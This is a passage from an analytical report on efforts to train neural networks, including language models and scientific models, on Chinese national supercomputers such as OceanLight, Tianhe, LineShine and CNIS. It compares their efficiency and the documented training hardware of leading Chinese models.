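3.15 × 10^23 / 10^18 = 315,000 seconds, or about 3.6 days

In theory, OceanLight could therefore have trained a model of GPT-3's size in less than a week in 2022, and a model requiring 10^25 FLOP in 116 days.

These times assume that a dense model would run as fast as BaGuaLu's MoE model and that nothing would break. The second assumption is certainly wrong. If each node fails once in five years on average, 96,000 nodes produce a failure every 27 minutes, or about 190 during the GPT-3 run. GPT-3's training state is only 2.8 terabytes, so saving it often is easy. The state of the 174-trillion-parameter model is a thousand times larger. A file system that writes 1 terabyte per second would need 46 minutes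 to save one copy, and another node would probably fail before it finished. Using fewer nodes would make failures less frequent but the run longer.

A long training run can also go wrong without any hardware fault. The loss sometimes jumps after weeks of steady progress, and the developers have to return to an earlier checkpoint and change the settings. The risk is presumably higher than usual with a new MoE router and FP16 on an unfamiliar chip, and a few hundred fast steps are unlikely to reveal the problem.

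### Tiny networks on the whole machine

Scientists have also used OceanLight to train neural networks for research results, but the networks were tiny. For *$2^{1296}$ Exponentially Complex Quantum Many-Body Simulation via Scalable Deep Learning Method* (2022), physicists trained networks of 16,443 to 421,953 parameters to find the lowest-energy state of quantum magnets. They used nearly 40 million cores, about 95 per parameter of the largest network.

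Tom's Hardware describes a similar calculation for molecules, run on 37 million cores. A neural network estimates where a molecule's electrons are likely to be. The program samples many possible electron arrangements, calculates the energy of each, and adjusts the network until its predictions match the molecule's true energy pattern.

Almost all the work in such a calculation is processing samples, which the nodes can do mostly independently. The quantum-magnet study's largest network takes up 3.4 megabytes in FP64, so every node can easily hold a copy, and its gradients take up thousands of times less space than those of a 7-billion-parameter language model. The experiments confirm that OceanLight can keep nearly all its cores working on a training problem. They hardly test the memory and network limits that make language models difficult to train, and the quantum-magnet study needed FP64,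 so it did not benefit from the chip's FP16 units.

### Language models on Sunway after BaGuaLu

Later Sunway papers deal with much smaller language models and more practical problems. *SwFormer*, published in November 2025, describes faster training for two GPT-3-style models with 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

The SW26010-Pro's six core groups can run separately or as a single unit that shares all the chip's memory. Each group has 16 GB of memory, enough for the training state of only a billion parameters, so larger models benefit from the shared mode. But programmers had written most of the fast neural-network routines for a single group, and the versions for all six were slower.

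SwFormer's developers cut each operation into small tiles, timed different tile sizes in advance and chose the fastest. For matrix multiplication, they merged small tiles into larger ones. They also rewrote the attention routine so that several core groups could work on one attention head, instead of just one group. With these changes, training ran up to 1.27 times as fast as with the earlier Sunway libraries. They then had the program reorder independent operations, which increased the speed by a further factor of up to 1.32. If both maximum gains applied to the same model, it would train about 1.7 times as fast as before.

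These gains are measured against other Sunway software, so they do not show how close the chip came to its peak. But the models are small enough that a research group could finish training one on a small share of OceanLight. At BaGuaLu's speed of about 10 teraflop/s per chip, 1,000 Sunway chips, or 1% of the machine, could train the 6.7-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens in about two weeks.

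Sunway's developers have also built a separate AI accelerator card that plugs into an ordinary server. The card has four core groups, each with 32 computing cores and about 15 GB of high-bandwidth memory. *SW-IntraCC*, by Zhao, Gu and colleagues, describes using 128 of these cards to train Llama 70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model design from Meta. Some of these researchers work at the national research center that builds the Sunway line.

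Training used 16 servers with eight cards each. The developers gave each server a sixteenth of the model's layers, so each batch passed through the servers in turn, and the eight cards in a server worked on different text. Within a card, the four core groups split each layer between them. Each card handled about 4.4 billion parameters, which needed 70 GB at 16 bytes each, more than the card's 60 GB of memory. The program had to divide some of this data among the eight cards or keep it in the server's own memory, and the developers do complain of frequent transfers between server and card.

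Communication took up more than 20% of the training time. A ring that can carry 100 GB/s links the four groups on a card, but the exchange that gives every group a full copy of the data reached only 34 GB/s. Most of the loss came from fixed delays. In the old method, the groups passed data around the ring in three rounds, and in each round the server spent about 25 microseconds starting the transfer and 15 waiting for all groups to finish. For an 8-megabyte exchange, moving the data took only about 20 microseconds per round.

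Zhao's team set aside part of the card's memory for all four groups to share. Each group writes its data there once and then reads what the others have written, so the server starts and synchronizes the exchange only once. This made the exchange up to 2.15 times as fast, with the largest gain at 4 megabytes. At the sizes typical of the Llama run, its speed rose less, from 34 to 57 GB/s, and the exchange that adds up partial results sped up by about 20%.

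Those figures come from a single card in one Inspur server, not from the 128-card cluster. If communication took 20% of the run, the faster exchanges would shorten the whole run by about 6%. The team also merged communication with the neighboring calculations so that the two overlap, which improved communication performance by a further 59%. At the same 20% share, perfect overlap would make the run at most about 1.25 times as fast.

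The card's existence may matter more than the speedup, because Sunway's engineers apparently decided that large language models needed a different processor from the one in OceanLight. The card has high-bandwidth memory and hardware built for matrix multiplication, both of which the supercomputer's chip lacks or has in a much weaker form. It also works in a standard server, like a GPU. A cluster of these cards could be housed in a company's data center just as well as in a national center.

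Software remains scarce for outsiders. *CodegenBench* (2026), a test of how well language models write fast code for different processors, includes 20 problems for the older SW26010 and describes them as especially hard because Sunway's instruction sets have so little public documentation or training data. AI coding tools could in principle do much of the porting that has held Sunway back, but they have few examples to learn from. Engineers with access to internal manuals can presumably get better results from these tools.

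### Training software for Tianhe

Less has been published about AI training on Tianhe machines than on Sunway machines. There appears to be no paper on training a language model across a large part of Tianhe-3, or on training one on Tianhe Xingyi, which the Guangzhou center promoted for this purpose.

The most relevant work is *MTTorch* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a PyTorch extension for the MT-3000. The extension, developed at Nankai University in Tianjin and the National University of Defense Technology, supplies the main operations for training transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Users can load it into different versions of PyTorch without changing PyTorch itself, so, unlike swCaffe, it isn't tied to an old framework.

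Two of the techniques address the chip's weak points. The first keeps two buffers for each stream of data and fills one while the cores work on the other, which reduces the time spent waiting for the slow main memory. The second speeds up reductions, in which many cores combine their numbers into one, such as a sum or a maximum. Transformers use reductions constantly, for instance to normalize values between layers.

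Wang's team reports speedups of up to eight times on one of the chip's four clusters and nearly linear scaling over several nodes, so twice as many nodes do almost twice as much work. Both results are encouraging but limited. The size of a speedup depends on how slow the baseline was. Near-linear scaling is easier to achieve with slow chips, because each spends longer calculating between exchanges of data, and scaling over several nodes is little evidence of how training would perform on 100,000.

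Other work on the MT-3000 covers running trained models. Qi, Fang and Zhang, also at the defense university, wrote a faster attention routine. Attention scores a token against the earlier ones and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, which requires summing over all the scores. FlashAttention, the standard method on GPUs, processes the scores in small blocks and updates the sum after each. These frequent summations are slow on the MT-3000, so the new routine postpones them until it has processed a much larger block.

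The innermost part of the routine reached up to 98% of the chip's theoretical peak, and the complete attention operation reached up to 85%. Specialists can clearly make individual operations fast on this chip, but a complete training run would probably reach a much lower share of peak because it also includes the backward pass and the exchange of gradients between nodes.

Power consumption would be a further handicap. Fang and colleagues report that the MT-3000 delivers 45.4 gigaflop/s per watt in FP64, which was excellent for simulation in 2022 and implies a power draw of about 255 watts. If the chip draws the same power in FP16, its peak efficiency is about 127 gigaflop/s per watt, compared with roughly 1,400 for an H100.

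Tianhe-3's FP16 peak of about 3.6 exaflop/s is still high enough for serious experiments. If its programmers could match BaGuaLu's 19% of peak, the machine would complete the arithmetic needed to train GPT-3 in five and a half days. At least part of the software needed for this has existed since Wang's team submitted its paper in November 2023, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

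## Training experiments on LineShine and CNIS in 2026

In 2026, two research teams trained neural networks across nearly all of LineShine, and one of them ran the same program on CNIS. Their models had billions of parameters, unlike the tiny physics networks that had used all of OceanLight. Both were scientific models. One restores compressed satellite images, and the other predicts the forces between atoms.

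After a prize-winning calculation drew attention to CNIS in November, 赵 (2026), in *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖*, used Sugon's announcements and public market information to identify it as the Sugon 8000, the core node of the National Supercomputing Internet in Zhengzhou. 赵 describes the Sugon 8000 as an entirely Chinese cluster of 100,000 cards. The training experiment used 45,056 accelerators, so it probably ran on part of the cluster or on an early stage of it. Hygon, a Sugon affiliate, is the most likely maker of the accelerators, but the article does not name the manufacturer.

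### A model that restores satellite images

Satellites record far more images than scientists can easily transmit, store or search. Zhang and colleagues want to compress these images by factors of up to 10,000, then use a large model on the ground to fill in the missing detail. In one example, 652 terabytes of global images shrink to 139 gigabytes.

They trained the model with flow matching, in which the training program mixes encoded images with random noise and the model learns to turn each mixture back into the image. To restore a picture, the model starts from pure noise and changes it in small steps, guided by the compressed data, the location and the date. Satellites photograph the same places repeatedly, so the model can learn what each place usually looks like.

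The version that ran on the full machine is a dense transformer with 6.3 billion parameters and 36 layers. It resembles a small language model, except that its tokens are pieces of images.

The restored images look right but are not very accurate. At about 6,100-fold compression, the model raised a standard measure of structural similarity from 0.59 to 0.92, where 1 means identical. The typical error per pixel fell much less, from about 22% to 18% of the full brightness range. A land-cover classifier did almost as well with restored images as with originals, though the dataset had only 896 images.

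### Fitting the training onto the LX2

The first obstacle was memory, because the model's training state takes up about 101 GB and each 38-core cluster on an LX2 processor has 4 GB of fast memory and 32 GB of DDR. The team ran a separate process on each cluster and divided the largest part of the state, the FP32 copy of the parameters and the two running averages, among the 64 clusters in four nodes. At 12 bytes per parameter, this part takes up 76 GB, or 1.2 GB per cluster.

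Memory access also slows with distance. A cluster reads its own fast memory at 450 GB/s but the other processor's at only 45 GB/s, so the team kept the heaviest traffic between neighboring clusters. The four clusters on a die split each image's tokens equally. In the attention layers, processing each token requires data from all the others, so the clusters pass their data around a ring through memory that all four can reach. In a test on 128 nodes, each training step took about 12.6 seconds with rings of eight clusters, which span two dies, instead of 5.3 with rings of four.

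The team timed the main operations with their data in each kind of memory to decide what to keep in fast memory. The backward pass of attention took 38 milliseconds with everything in DDR and 19.5 with everything in fast memory. The forward pass of an ordinary matrix layer improved only from 6.2 to 5.4 milliseconds. In the forward pass, the program therefore reserves fast memory for the results of attention and frees it once it has converted them to 16 bits. In the backward pass, it puts almost everything in fast memory because most of the data is short-lived. Parameter gradients have to be kept longer, so the program moves them to DDR.

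The remaining difficulty was software written for GPUs. Besides writing its own matrix routines and using the separate thread to launch operations, the team had to overlap communication with calculation because existing libraries handle BF16 data poorly on CPUs. The table shows how long one training step of the 6.3-billion-parameter model took on a single node as the team added each improvement.

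| Version of the program | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| Supplier's math library | 51.3 |
| + placement of data in fast memory | 26.3 |
| + new matrix and vector routines | 7.7 |
| + faster communication | 6.1 |
| + separate launching thread | 5.0 |

Together these changes made training 10.3 times as fast. The new routines helped most, so the supplier's library must have left the matrix units idle much of the time. A developer running ordinary PyTorch code on LineShine in early 2026 would probably have seen a training speed close to that in the first row.

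Later users may find it easier to get started. Dongarra reports that LineShine's software now includes an attention routine that is on average 13.6 times as fast as the previous best, and matrix multiplication up to 1.75 times as fast as in the supplier's library. The center also has a tool that converts suitable calculations to use the matrix units without changes to the source code.

### What the 1.54 exaflop/s measures

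The training program sustained 1.54 exaflop/s in BF16 on 20,480 nodes with 40,960 LX2 processors. The processors' combined BF16 peak is 9.83 exaflop/s, so the MFU was 15.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also report a "peak" of 2.16 exaflop/s, which counts only time spent on the forward and backward calculations and excludes communication and reading data. Training as a whole always ran slower, and the difference between the two speeds shows that these other tasks took up about 29% of each step. But even during the calculations, the processors reached only 22% of their maximum speed, so most of the loss happened inside the nodes rather than on the network.

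Several news reports mistook the training speed for the machine's speed. BGR's *China Has Made A Supercomputer Work Without A GPU* describes LineShine as capable of "up to 1.54 exaflops", and TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops* makes the same mistake in its headline. Tom's Hardware makes it in its headline and opening, but later explains that the number refers to training. LineShine's peak on the same nodes is more than six times as high in BF16, and 2.47 exaflop/s even in FP64. All three articles also put the core count at about 2.45 million. The machine's 40,960 processors have 304 cores each, for a total of 12,451,840, so the reported figure is evidently missing its leading 1.

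The team compared the result with earlier training runs. The most useful comparison is with MegaScale, a training system that the Chinese internet company ByteDance described in 2024. The table also includes a 2021 run with Nvidia's Megatron-LM software and a 2024 run with AxoNN, a training system from academic researchers. The combined peaks are calculated from the number of chips.

| Run | Parameters | Chips | Combined 16-bit peak, exaflop/s | Sustained, exaflop/s | MFU |
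|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 1 trillion | 3,072 Nvidia A100s | 0.96 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MegaScale | 175 billion | 12,288 Nvidia A100s | 3.83 | 2.17 | 55% |
| AxoNN | 60 billion | 6,144 Nvidia H100s | 6.08 | 1.42 | 23% |
| Satellite-image model | 6.3 billion | 40,960 LX2s | 9.83 | 1.54 | 15.7% |

The MegaScale run was 40% faster than the LineShine run, on a cluster with well under half the peak performance. About 8,750 A100s running at MegaScale's speed per chip would have matched the LineShine run. An LX2 has about three-quarters of an A100's 16-bit peak, but in these runs each LX2 did only about a fifth as much useful work as an A100.

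An MFU of 15.7% is low by company standards but reasonable for a new machine. AxoNN reached only 23% on H100s, which have much better software. The one other large CPU run in the team's comparison, a cosmology model on 16,384 of the Fujitsu processors used in Japan's Fugaku, reached about 2%.

For each configuration, the team ran 20 steps and averaged the timings of the last ten. A full-machine step must have taken between six and seven seconds, so the run that produced the 1.54 exaflop/s figure lasted only about two minutes.

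The team also presents evidence that the full machine learned better. Starting from the same partly trained model, it reached a given error in 50 steps, while four nodes had not reached it after more than 5,000. Each full-machine step processed 252 million tokens. If every node had the same amount of work in both runs, four nodes processed only about 49,000 tokens per step, so their 5,000 steps covered about as much data as one step on the full machine. The full machine had therefore seen about 50 times as much data when the two runs were compared. The test confirms that training with such large batches is stable, but provides little evidence about whether the machine learned more from each image.

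### Forces between atoms, on both machines

The other model, MatRIS-MoE, replaces slow quantum-mechanical calculations of the forces between atoms. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* describes training it on 473 million arrangements of atoms, from small molecules to crystals and catalysts. The model treats each arrangement as a network with links between neighboring atoms. The dataset has about 3.6 trillion links, which account for most of the computation, much as tokens do in a language model.

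A language model needs one forward and one backward pass per training step, but MatRIS-MoE needs four passes. The forward pass predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms. A backward pass calculates how that energy would change if each atom moved slightly, which gives the forces. To correct errors in the forces, the program differentiates this calculation again in a third pass. The fourth pass corrects errors in the energy. The second derivatives roughly double both the arithmetic and the memory. The model also needs FP32 to keep the forces accurate enough for stable simulations.

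Training packages for language models do not support this procedure at scale, so the team wrote its own, called Janus. It divides the parameters, the experts and the networks of atoms among the chips. The router in MatRIS-MoE picks experts by chemical element, so Janus can determine at the start of each step which experts it will need. It assigns the busiest experts to the chips with the least work and fetches only the parameters of the experts in use.

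The largest version has 11.5 billion parameters, of which 2.9 billion are active for each input. The table shows its results, including times for 1,000 steps calculated from the team's step times, scaling efficiency and start-up times.

| | LineShine | CNIS |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 peak | 4.94 exaflop/s | 2.95 exaflop/s |
| Speed during training | 1.20 exaflop/s (24%) | 1.05 exaflop/s (36%) |
| Speed including start-up | 1.03 exaflop/s (21%) | 0.76 exaflop/s (26%) |
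| Start-up time | 24 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 steps with start-up | about 2.9 hours | about 1.1 hours |
| Seconds per step before and after tuning, on an eighth of the machine | 40.7 and 8.1 | 7.7 and 2.7 |

Steps took longer on LineShine partly because they used larger batches, of up to about 15,000 arrangements compared with 4,000 on CNIS. Tuning helped more on LineShine, largely because standard PyTorch operations had hardly used its fast memory.

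These percentages are not quite MFU, because the team measured all the arithmetic the program performed, whereas Zhang and colleagues calculated the amount from their model's design.

Near the full size of either machine, efficiency depends heavily on batch size. When the team increased the batch size in proportion to the number of nodes, eight times as many nodes gave over 90% of the ideal speedup. With a fixed batch size, efficiency fell to 54% on CNIS and 51% on LineShine, because each chip had too little work and exchanging gradients took up more of the time. Even these figures may be too high, since the reported number of links processed per second only about doubled.

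Citing limits on time and computing power, the team fully trained only the smallest version, which has 1.09 billion parameters, 0.19 billion of them active. It used the two larger versions only for speed tests. On a test with highly strained molecules, the trained model had an average error of 0.85 kilocalories per mole. UMA, the best of its rivals on that test, had an average error of 0.93 and took 21 days to train on 256 Nvidia H200 GPUs.

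The training time for the largest version is unclear. The team writes that its methods reduce training from weeks to hours, and says that 1,000 steps cover 30 million arrangements. At that rate, one pass through the dataset on CNIS would take about half a day. But with the batch sizes the team gives elsewhere, one pass would take three to four days on either machine. The team tested how well the model learns only with batches of up to 4,096 arrangements and on 1% of the data, so the larger batches on LineShine remain a risk.

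### What carries over to language models

The satellite-image model is the better guide to language models because its matrix layers, attention and normalization would work much the same way on text. The placement of data in fast memory, the ring of neighboring clusters and the separate launching thread should carry over too. A language model also needs an output layer that scores every token in its vocabulary, but this is another large matrix multiplication, which suits the LX2.

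The batch size is harder to transfer. With 252 million tokens per step, each LX2 processed about 6,150 tokens. MegaScale used 12.5 million tokens per step for a model with 28 times as many parameters. A batch of that size spread over all of LineShine would give each processor about 305 tokens. A language model on the full machine would face the same problem as MatRIS-MoE with a fixed batch, and its MFU would probably be well below 15.7%. Using a tenth of the machine would avoid much of this problem but would provide only a tenth of the peak performance.

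Larger models are also untested. The satellite-image model's training state would fit in the memory of a single node. A dense model with 100 billion parameters would need 1.6 terabytes, nearly three times a node's memory, before counting intermediate results. Splitting its layers across chips would add traffic that the satellite-image run did not have. Janus showed that LineShine can run a model whose parameters are spread over several clusters, but that model also had far fewer than 100 billion parameters.

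MatRIS-MoE is in some ways a harder test than a language model. Language models need no second derivatives, and standard training packages already support them. But some of the optimizations that helped MatRIS-MoE would not help a language model. One was planning the use of experts for a whole step in advance, which a language model usually can't do because the router in each layer depends on the results of earlier layers. On CNIS, the team also halved the traffic between experts by converting FP32 data to FP16, but language models normally send this data in 16 bits already.

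The use of FP32 matters most for CNIS. Its accelerators are about seven times as fast in FP16 as in FP32, but their memory bandwidth is the same. To keep the FP16 units busy, a program has to use each number it fetches about 3.6 times as often as in FP32. MatRIS-MoE's 36% of peak in FP32 therefore does not show that a language model would reach 36% in FP16. However, a language model would need only 5% of the FP16 peak to match MatRIS-MoE's 1.05 exaflop/s. CNIS is probably the better of the two machines for language models, but its 16-bit training speed is unknown.

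These experiments differ most from the training of a real language model in duration. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model on the French supercomputer Jean Zay took about three months and 574,564 H100 GPU-hours. The model was trained on about 2.3 trillion tokens, so training required around 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP. LineShine could do that much computation in 17 hours at 1.54 exaflop/s, but no published training run on the machine has lasted nearly that long.

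LineShine's benchmark result is some evidence that its processors are reliable. Dongarra gives the size of the HPL problem as 37,647,359 equations, which take about four and a half hours to solve at 2.198 exaflop/s. If each of the 45,360 processors failed once in five years on average, about five would have failed in that time. An HPL run normally has to start again after a failure, so the processors probably fail less often than that. Even with a failure rate ten times lower, a run on the whole machine would stop about every ten hours.

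Training large language models has been difficult on other state supercomputers too. *Apertus*, a 70-billion-parameter language model, was trained on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with Nvidia chips. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how engineers first had to remove storage bottlenecks and stabilize the network. LineShine and CNIS have their own networks and far less training software, so their engineers will probably have at least as much work to do.

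### The Gordon Bell Prize and the search for a language model

Both training papers contain a justification for the Gordon Bell Prize. According to Dongarra, researchers submitted 14 projects that used LineShine in 2026, of which three became finalists for the main prize and three for the related climate prize. He lists both training projects among the machine's applications but does not identify the finalists.

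The main 2026 Gordon Bell Prize went to neither training project but to a quantum-chemistry calculation of the iron-molybdenum cofactor, a cluster of atoms that helps bacteria turn nitrogen into ammonia. Swayne (2026) reports in *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize* that the program sustained 1.456 exaflop/s in FP64 on 20,480 LineShine nodes, or 58.9% of peak, and 5.626 exaflop/s in mixed precision. The mixed-precision speed is more than three and a half times that of the satellite-image training. LineShine can evidently use much of its peak speed on a suitable problem, so better software could still make training considerably faster.

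The winning team also tuned its program for CNIS. *国家超算互联网助两项成果夺冠入围2026年戈登·贝尔奖* (赵, 2026) reports that all development took place on the Sugon 8000. The same machine used 24,576 accelerators to run a global weather simulation that was a finalist for the climate prize. *2026年度戈登·贝尔气候建模奖发布，中国企业首次入围* (赵, 2026) reports that the accelerators did more than 99% of the computing in that simulation. Neither result involves training a large model.

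Nobody appears to have published an account of training a language model on LineShine or CNIS. The other papers about large LineShine runs mostly describe simulations. *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026) reports calculations of how electrons behave in materials. Feng and colleagues simulate a brain with 100 trillion synapses, and their simulation is closer to a weather model than to BaGuaLu's "brain scale" networks. Some of the weather and drug-discovery projects that Dongarra describes include AI models, but the speeds he gives are for complete scientific workflows, not for training.

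Language models run on the Sugon 8000. 赵 reports that the National Supercomputing Internet has used it to adapt and optimize more than 2,300 open-source models. Adapting a model usually means making someone else's trained model run well on new hardware, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train it. A company might have trained a language model there without publishing anything, since customers of a computing service have little reason to describe their runs in scientific papers.

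## Finished models: which were trained at state centers

Tianhe Tianyuan, which the Tianjin center announced in May 2023, is the finished language model with the clearest public link to a national supercomputing center, but the announcement did not name the chips. The evidence that WuDao 2.0, from 2021, was trained on a Sunway machine is weaker. The leading Chinese models with known training hardware were trained on Nvidia GPUs or Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators, and none has a known link to a center.

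Announcements often use phrases such as "powered by" without specifying what computing took place. Training a model from scratch means starting with random parameters and doing all the arithmetic. Adapting an open model means training somebody else's finished parameters a little further, usually with a small fraction of the original computation. A center may also just run a finished model for its users, which involves no training.

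### WuDao 2.0 and the Sunway claim

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which later took part in BaGuaLu, launched WuDao 2.0 in June 2021. The academy said the model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Feng reported in the South China Morning Post that more than 100 scientists worked on the project. Du wrote in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (2021) that the team made quick progress partly because it could "tap into China's supercomputing clusters", with help from members who had also worked on national supercomputing projects.

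The academy had suitable software in FastMoE, which adds MoE models to PyTorch and runs on both supercomputers and ordinary GPUs. Some reports have linked the largest WuDao model to a Sunway machine, but Du does not name the supercomputer. Neither does *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布* (华, 2021), a report on the launch in the state-run Science and Technology Daily.

Ding and Xiao (2023) point out in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* that WuDao 2.0 was a family of models. They found no paper that clearly describes the one with 1.75 trillion parameters. The smaller models are better documented, and most of them used Nvidia hardware. The academy and its partners trained the image generator CogView on 512 V100 GPUs, and WenLan 2.0, which handles text and images, on 112 A100s for ten days. The benchmark wins the academy announced at launch came from smaller models such as CogView.

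WuDao 2.0's largest model could plausibly have run on OceanLight, which was reportedly working by March 2021. BaGuaLu later reported testing a model with 1.93 trillion parameters on the same machine. But an MoE model's parameter count is a poor guide to its training. Without a paper or test results for the largest model, WuDao 2.0 is weak evidence that anyone finished a useful model on a Sunway machine.

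### Tianhe Tianyuan in Tianjin

The Tianjin center developed Tianhe Tianyuan itself. *China unveils supercomputer-powered rival to ChatGPT* (Ma, Liu and Yang, 2023) reports that the model was trained on about 350 billion tokens. The text included novels, ancient literature, encyclopedias, news, and specialist material on law, healthcare and traditional Chinese medicine. So much general text suggests that the center trained the model from scratch, since developers adapting an open model seldom need hundreds of billions of tokens.

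The hardware is harder to identify. The announcement credits "domestic supercomputing and intelligent computing platforms", and "intelligent computing" usually means clusters of AI accelerators. The model could have run on Tianhe processors, separate accelerator cards, or both.

The number of tokens does not settle the question, because the job may have been small. The announcement gives no parameter count, but if the model had 7 billion parameters, training it took:

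6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^11) = 1.47 × 10^22 FLOP

About 1,000 MT-3000 chips, less than 1% of Tianhe-3, could do this in 53 days at a tenth of their FP16 peak. 64 Nvidia A100s could do it in three weeks at 40% MFU. MTTorch, the MT-3000's PyTorch extension, dates from a paper its developers submitted six months after the launch, although the center may have had its own tools earlier.

The center hoped that Tianyuan would encourage the use of Chinese supercomputers for AI. The center announced no benchmark scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model was good enough to choose over the alternatives. Tianyuan probably shows that a national center could complete a modest training run in 2023, but it is little evidence of whether one could train a larger model.

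### Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Zhengzhou

Less is documented about models trained at the other centers. China Daily named no model in its report on the launch of Tianhe Xingyi in Guangzhou. Universities or local companies may well have trained modest models at Guangzhou, Chengdu or Shenzhen and announced them only locally, so the lack of reports does not show that these centers have produced none.

In June 2026, the technology news service 快科技 (2026) reported in *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* that a Shenzhen institute and its partners, including Huawei, had trained all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a cluster of roughly 1,000 Chinese Ascend 910C accelerators. The project is easy to mistake for work at the national supercomputing center in Shenzhen, but the article does not mention the center.

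The team also started from an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already trained. They trained it for more than 1,500 additional steps and fine-tuned it on 3,000 examples of mathematical modeling tasks. The title of their paper, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), therefore describes the work as "post-training". At the final speed of 27 seconds per step, 1,500 steps take only about eleven hours, though the article mentions several days of continuous training.

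Of the machines in the state system, the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou is the most likely to produce a finished language model. It came into service in July 2026, and the Communist Party newspaper 人民日报 (2026) lists large-model training among its uses in *首个全国产10万卡人工智能超集群正式投用 “超级大脑”运转起来*. The article names no finished language model. The closest example it gives is a new "large weather model" that the machine helped scientists develop and deploy, but it does not say how much of the training took place in Zhengzhou.

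Two months later, the Zhengzhou node published its first application results, which were physics simulations. The state broadcaster CCTV reported in *我国算力基础设施取得应用新进展* (2026) that a new numerical weather model had produced a ten-day global forecast in one hour, with grid cells 5 kilometers across. Scientists also tested a version with 3-kilometer cells.

The accelerators in Zhengzhou probably come from Hygon, and at least one team has finished a generative model on Hygon cards. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a text-to-image model trained on 224 of Hygon's K100 AI cards. Like the CNIS accelerators, the cards have ROCm-compatible software, but the team still needed help from Sugon's engineers to adapt its program. The cluster was small, with 56 servers. Its combined 16-bit peak of 44 petaflop/s is about that of 44 Nvidia H100s, and any company could run a cluster of this size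 in its own data center.

### Models for weather, materials and biology

The evidence for finished models trained on state supercomputers is stronger for scientific models than for language models. The materials team that used LineShine and CNIS finished training the smallest version of MatRIS-MoE, but the satellite-image team used all of LineShine mainly for short tests.

In weather research, AI is often only part of a conventional simulation. *An AI-Enhanced 1km-Resolution Seamless Global Weather and Climate Model* describes a program that ran on 34 million cores of the new Sunway machine. With 1-kilometer cells, it simulated 181 days of weather per day of computing. Neural networks in such programs typically replace calculations of processes too small for the grid, such as the formation of individual clouds. The reported speed is for running the networks inside the simulation, and scientists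 could have trained them on a few GPUs elsewhere.

The WuDao family included Wensu, a biology model that Du says could predict the three-dimensional structures of proteins. As with the largest WuDao model, it is unclear what hardware Wensu was trained on.

### The hardware behind China's leading models

Ding and Xiao collected the hardware details of 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022. Their table lists Nvidia GPUs for 16 of the models, no chip maker for seven, and only Chinese chips for three. Two of those three used Ascend chips. The third was BaGuaLu, a scaling demonstration run on OceanLight, which Ding and Xiao place at the national supercomputing center in Wuxi. If they are right about the location, OceanLight is the only national-center machine in the table.

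State computing helped train finished models in that period, but outside the national centers. Peng Cheng Lab, a government-sponsored laboratory in Shenzhen, supplied Ascend processors for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a model with 260 billion parameters. Its partner, the search company Baidu, used its own Nvidia V100s. The lab also worked with Huawei to train PanGu-α on 2,048 Ascend processors. Huawei's team stopped training the 200-billion-parameter version after 40 billion tokens, less than a seventh of the number used to train GPT-3. Ding and Xiao cite this as a sign that some Chinese developers were short of computing power.

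DeepSeek-V3, the model that made the company famous, was also trained on Nvidia hardware. According to the abstract of *DeepSeek-V3*, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. That equals 2,000 GPUs running for about 58 days.

The evidence for DeepSeek's 2026 models is more ambiguous. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company tested a fast routine for MoE layers on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei Ascend processors, but this doesn't show that it trained the models on both. To make the backward pass repeatable, DeepSeek's training software gives each streaming multiprocessor, the basic computing block of an Nvidia GPU, its own buffer for adding up gradients. DeepSeek therefore evidently wrote at least some of its training code for Nvidia chips, though it could have used Ascend for part of the work.

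The training hardware is uncertain for the latest models in three other leading families, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM, so any of them could be an exception to the pattern. News reports about these models and domestic chips mostly concern serving, which doesn't show where the models were trained. In August 2026, CCTV's *国产大模型与算力平台“双向奔赴” 带来哪些新机遇？* reported that several Chinese computing platforms had adapted Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, within a day of its release. When Zhipu tested its latest model anonymously on an international platform, Chinese chips handled all the requests.

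China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, has made the strongest public claims of domestic training. In 2024 it said it had trained two language models, one with a trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese chips. It did not name the chips, but it has a partnership with Huawei (Jiang, *China Telecom say AI model with 1 trillion parameters*). In January 2026, Huawei's AI software project, MindSpore, announced TeleChat3-105B, an open China Telecom model that it said was trained wholly domestically (MindSpore, 2026). The model has 105 billion parameters, 4.7 billion of them active. Its developers used MindSpore, so they most likely trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips.

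| Model | Training hardware | Owner or site of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| WuDao 2.0, largest model (2021) | Undocumented, reportedly Sunway | Unclear |
| PanGu-α (2021) | 2,048 Ascend 910s | Unclear |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan (2021) | Nvidia V100s and Ascend 910s | Baidu; Peng Cheng Lab |
| GLM-130B (2022) | Nvidia A100s | Unclear |
| Tianhe Tianyuan (2023) | Chinese platforms, chips unnamed | Probably the Tianjin center |
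| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Nvidia H800s | Unclear |
| China Telecom's trillion-parameter model (2024) | Chinese chips, unnamed | Unclear |
| TeleChat3-105B (2026) | Chinese chips, probably Ascend | Unclear |
| JuZhou 1.0 (2026) | 224 Hygon K100 AI cards | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Unclear, probably Nvidia at least in part | Unclear |
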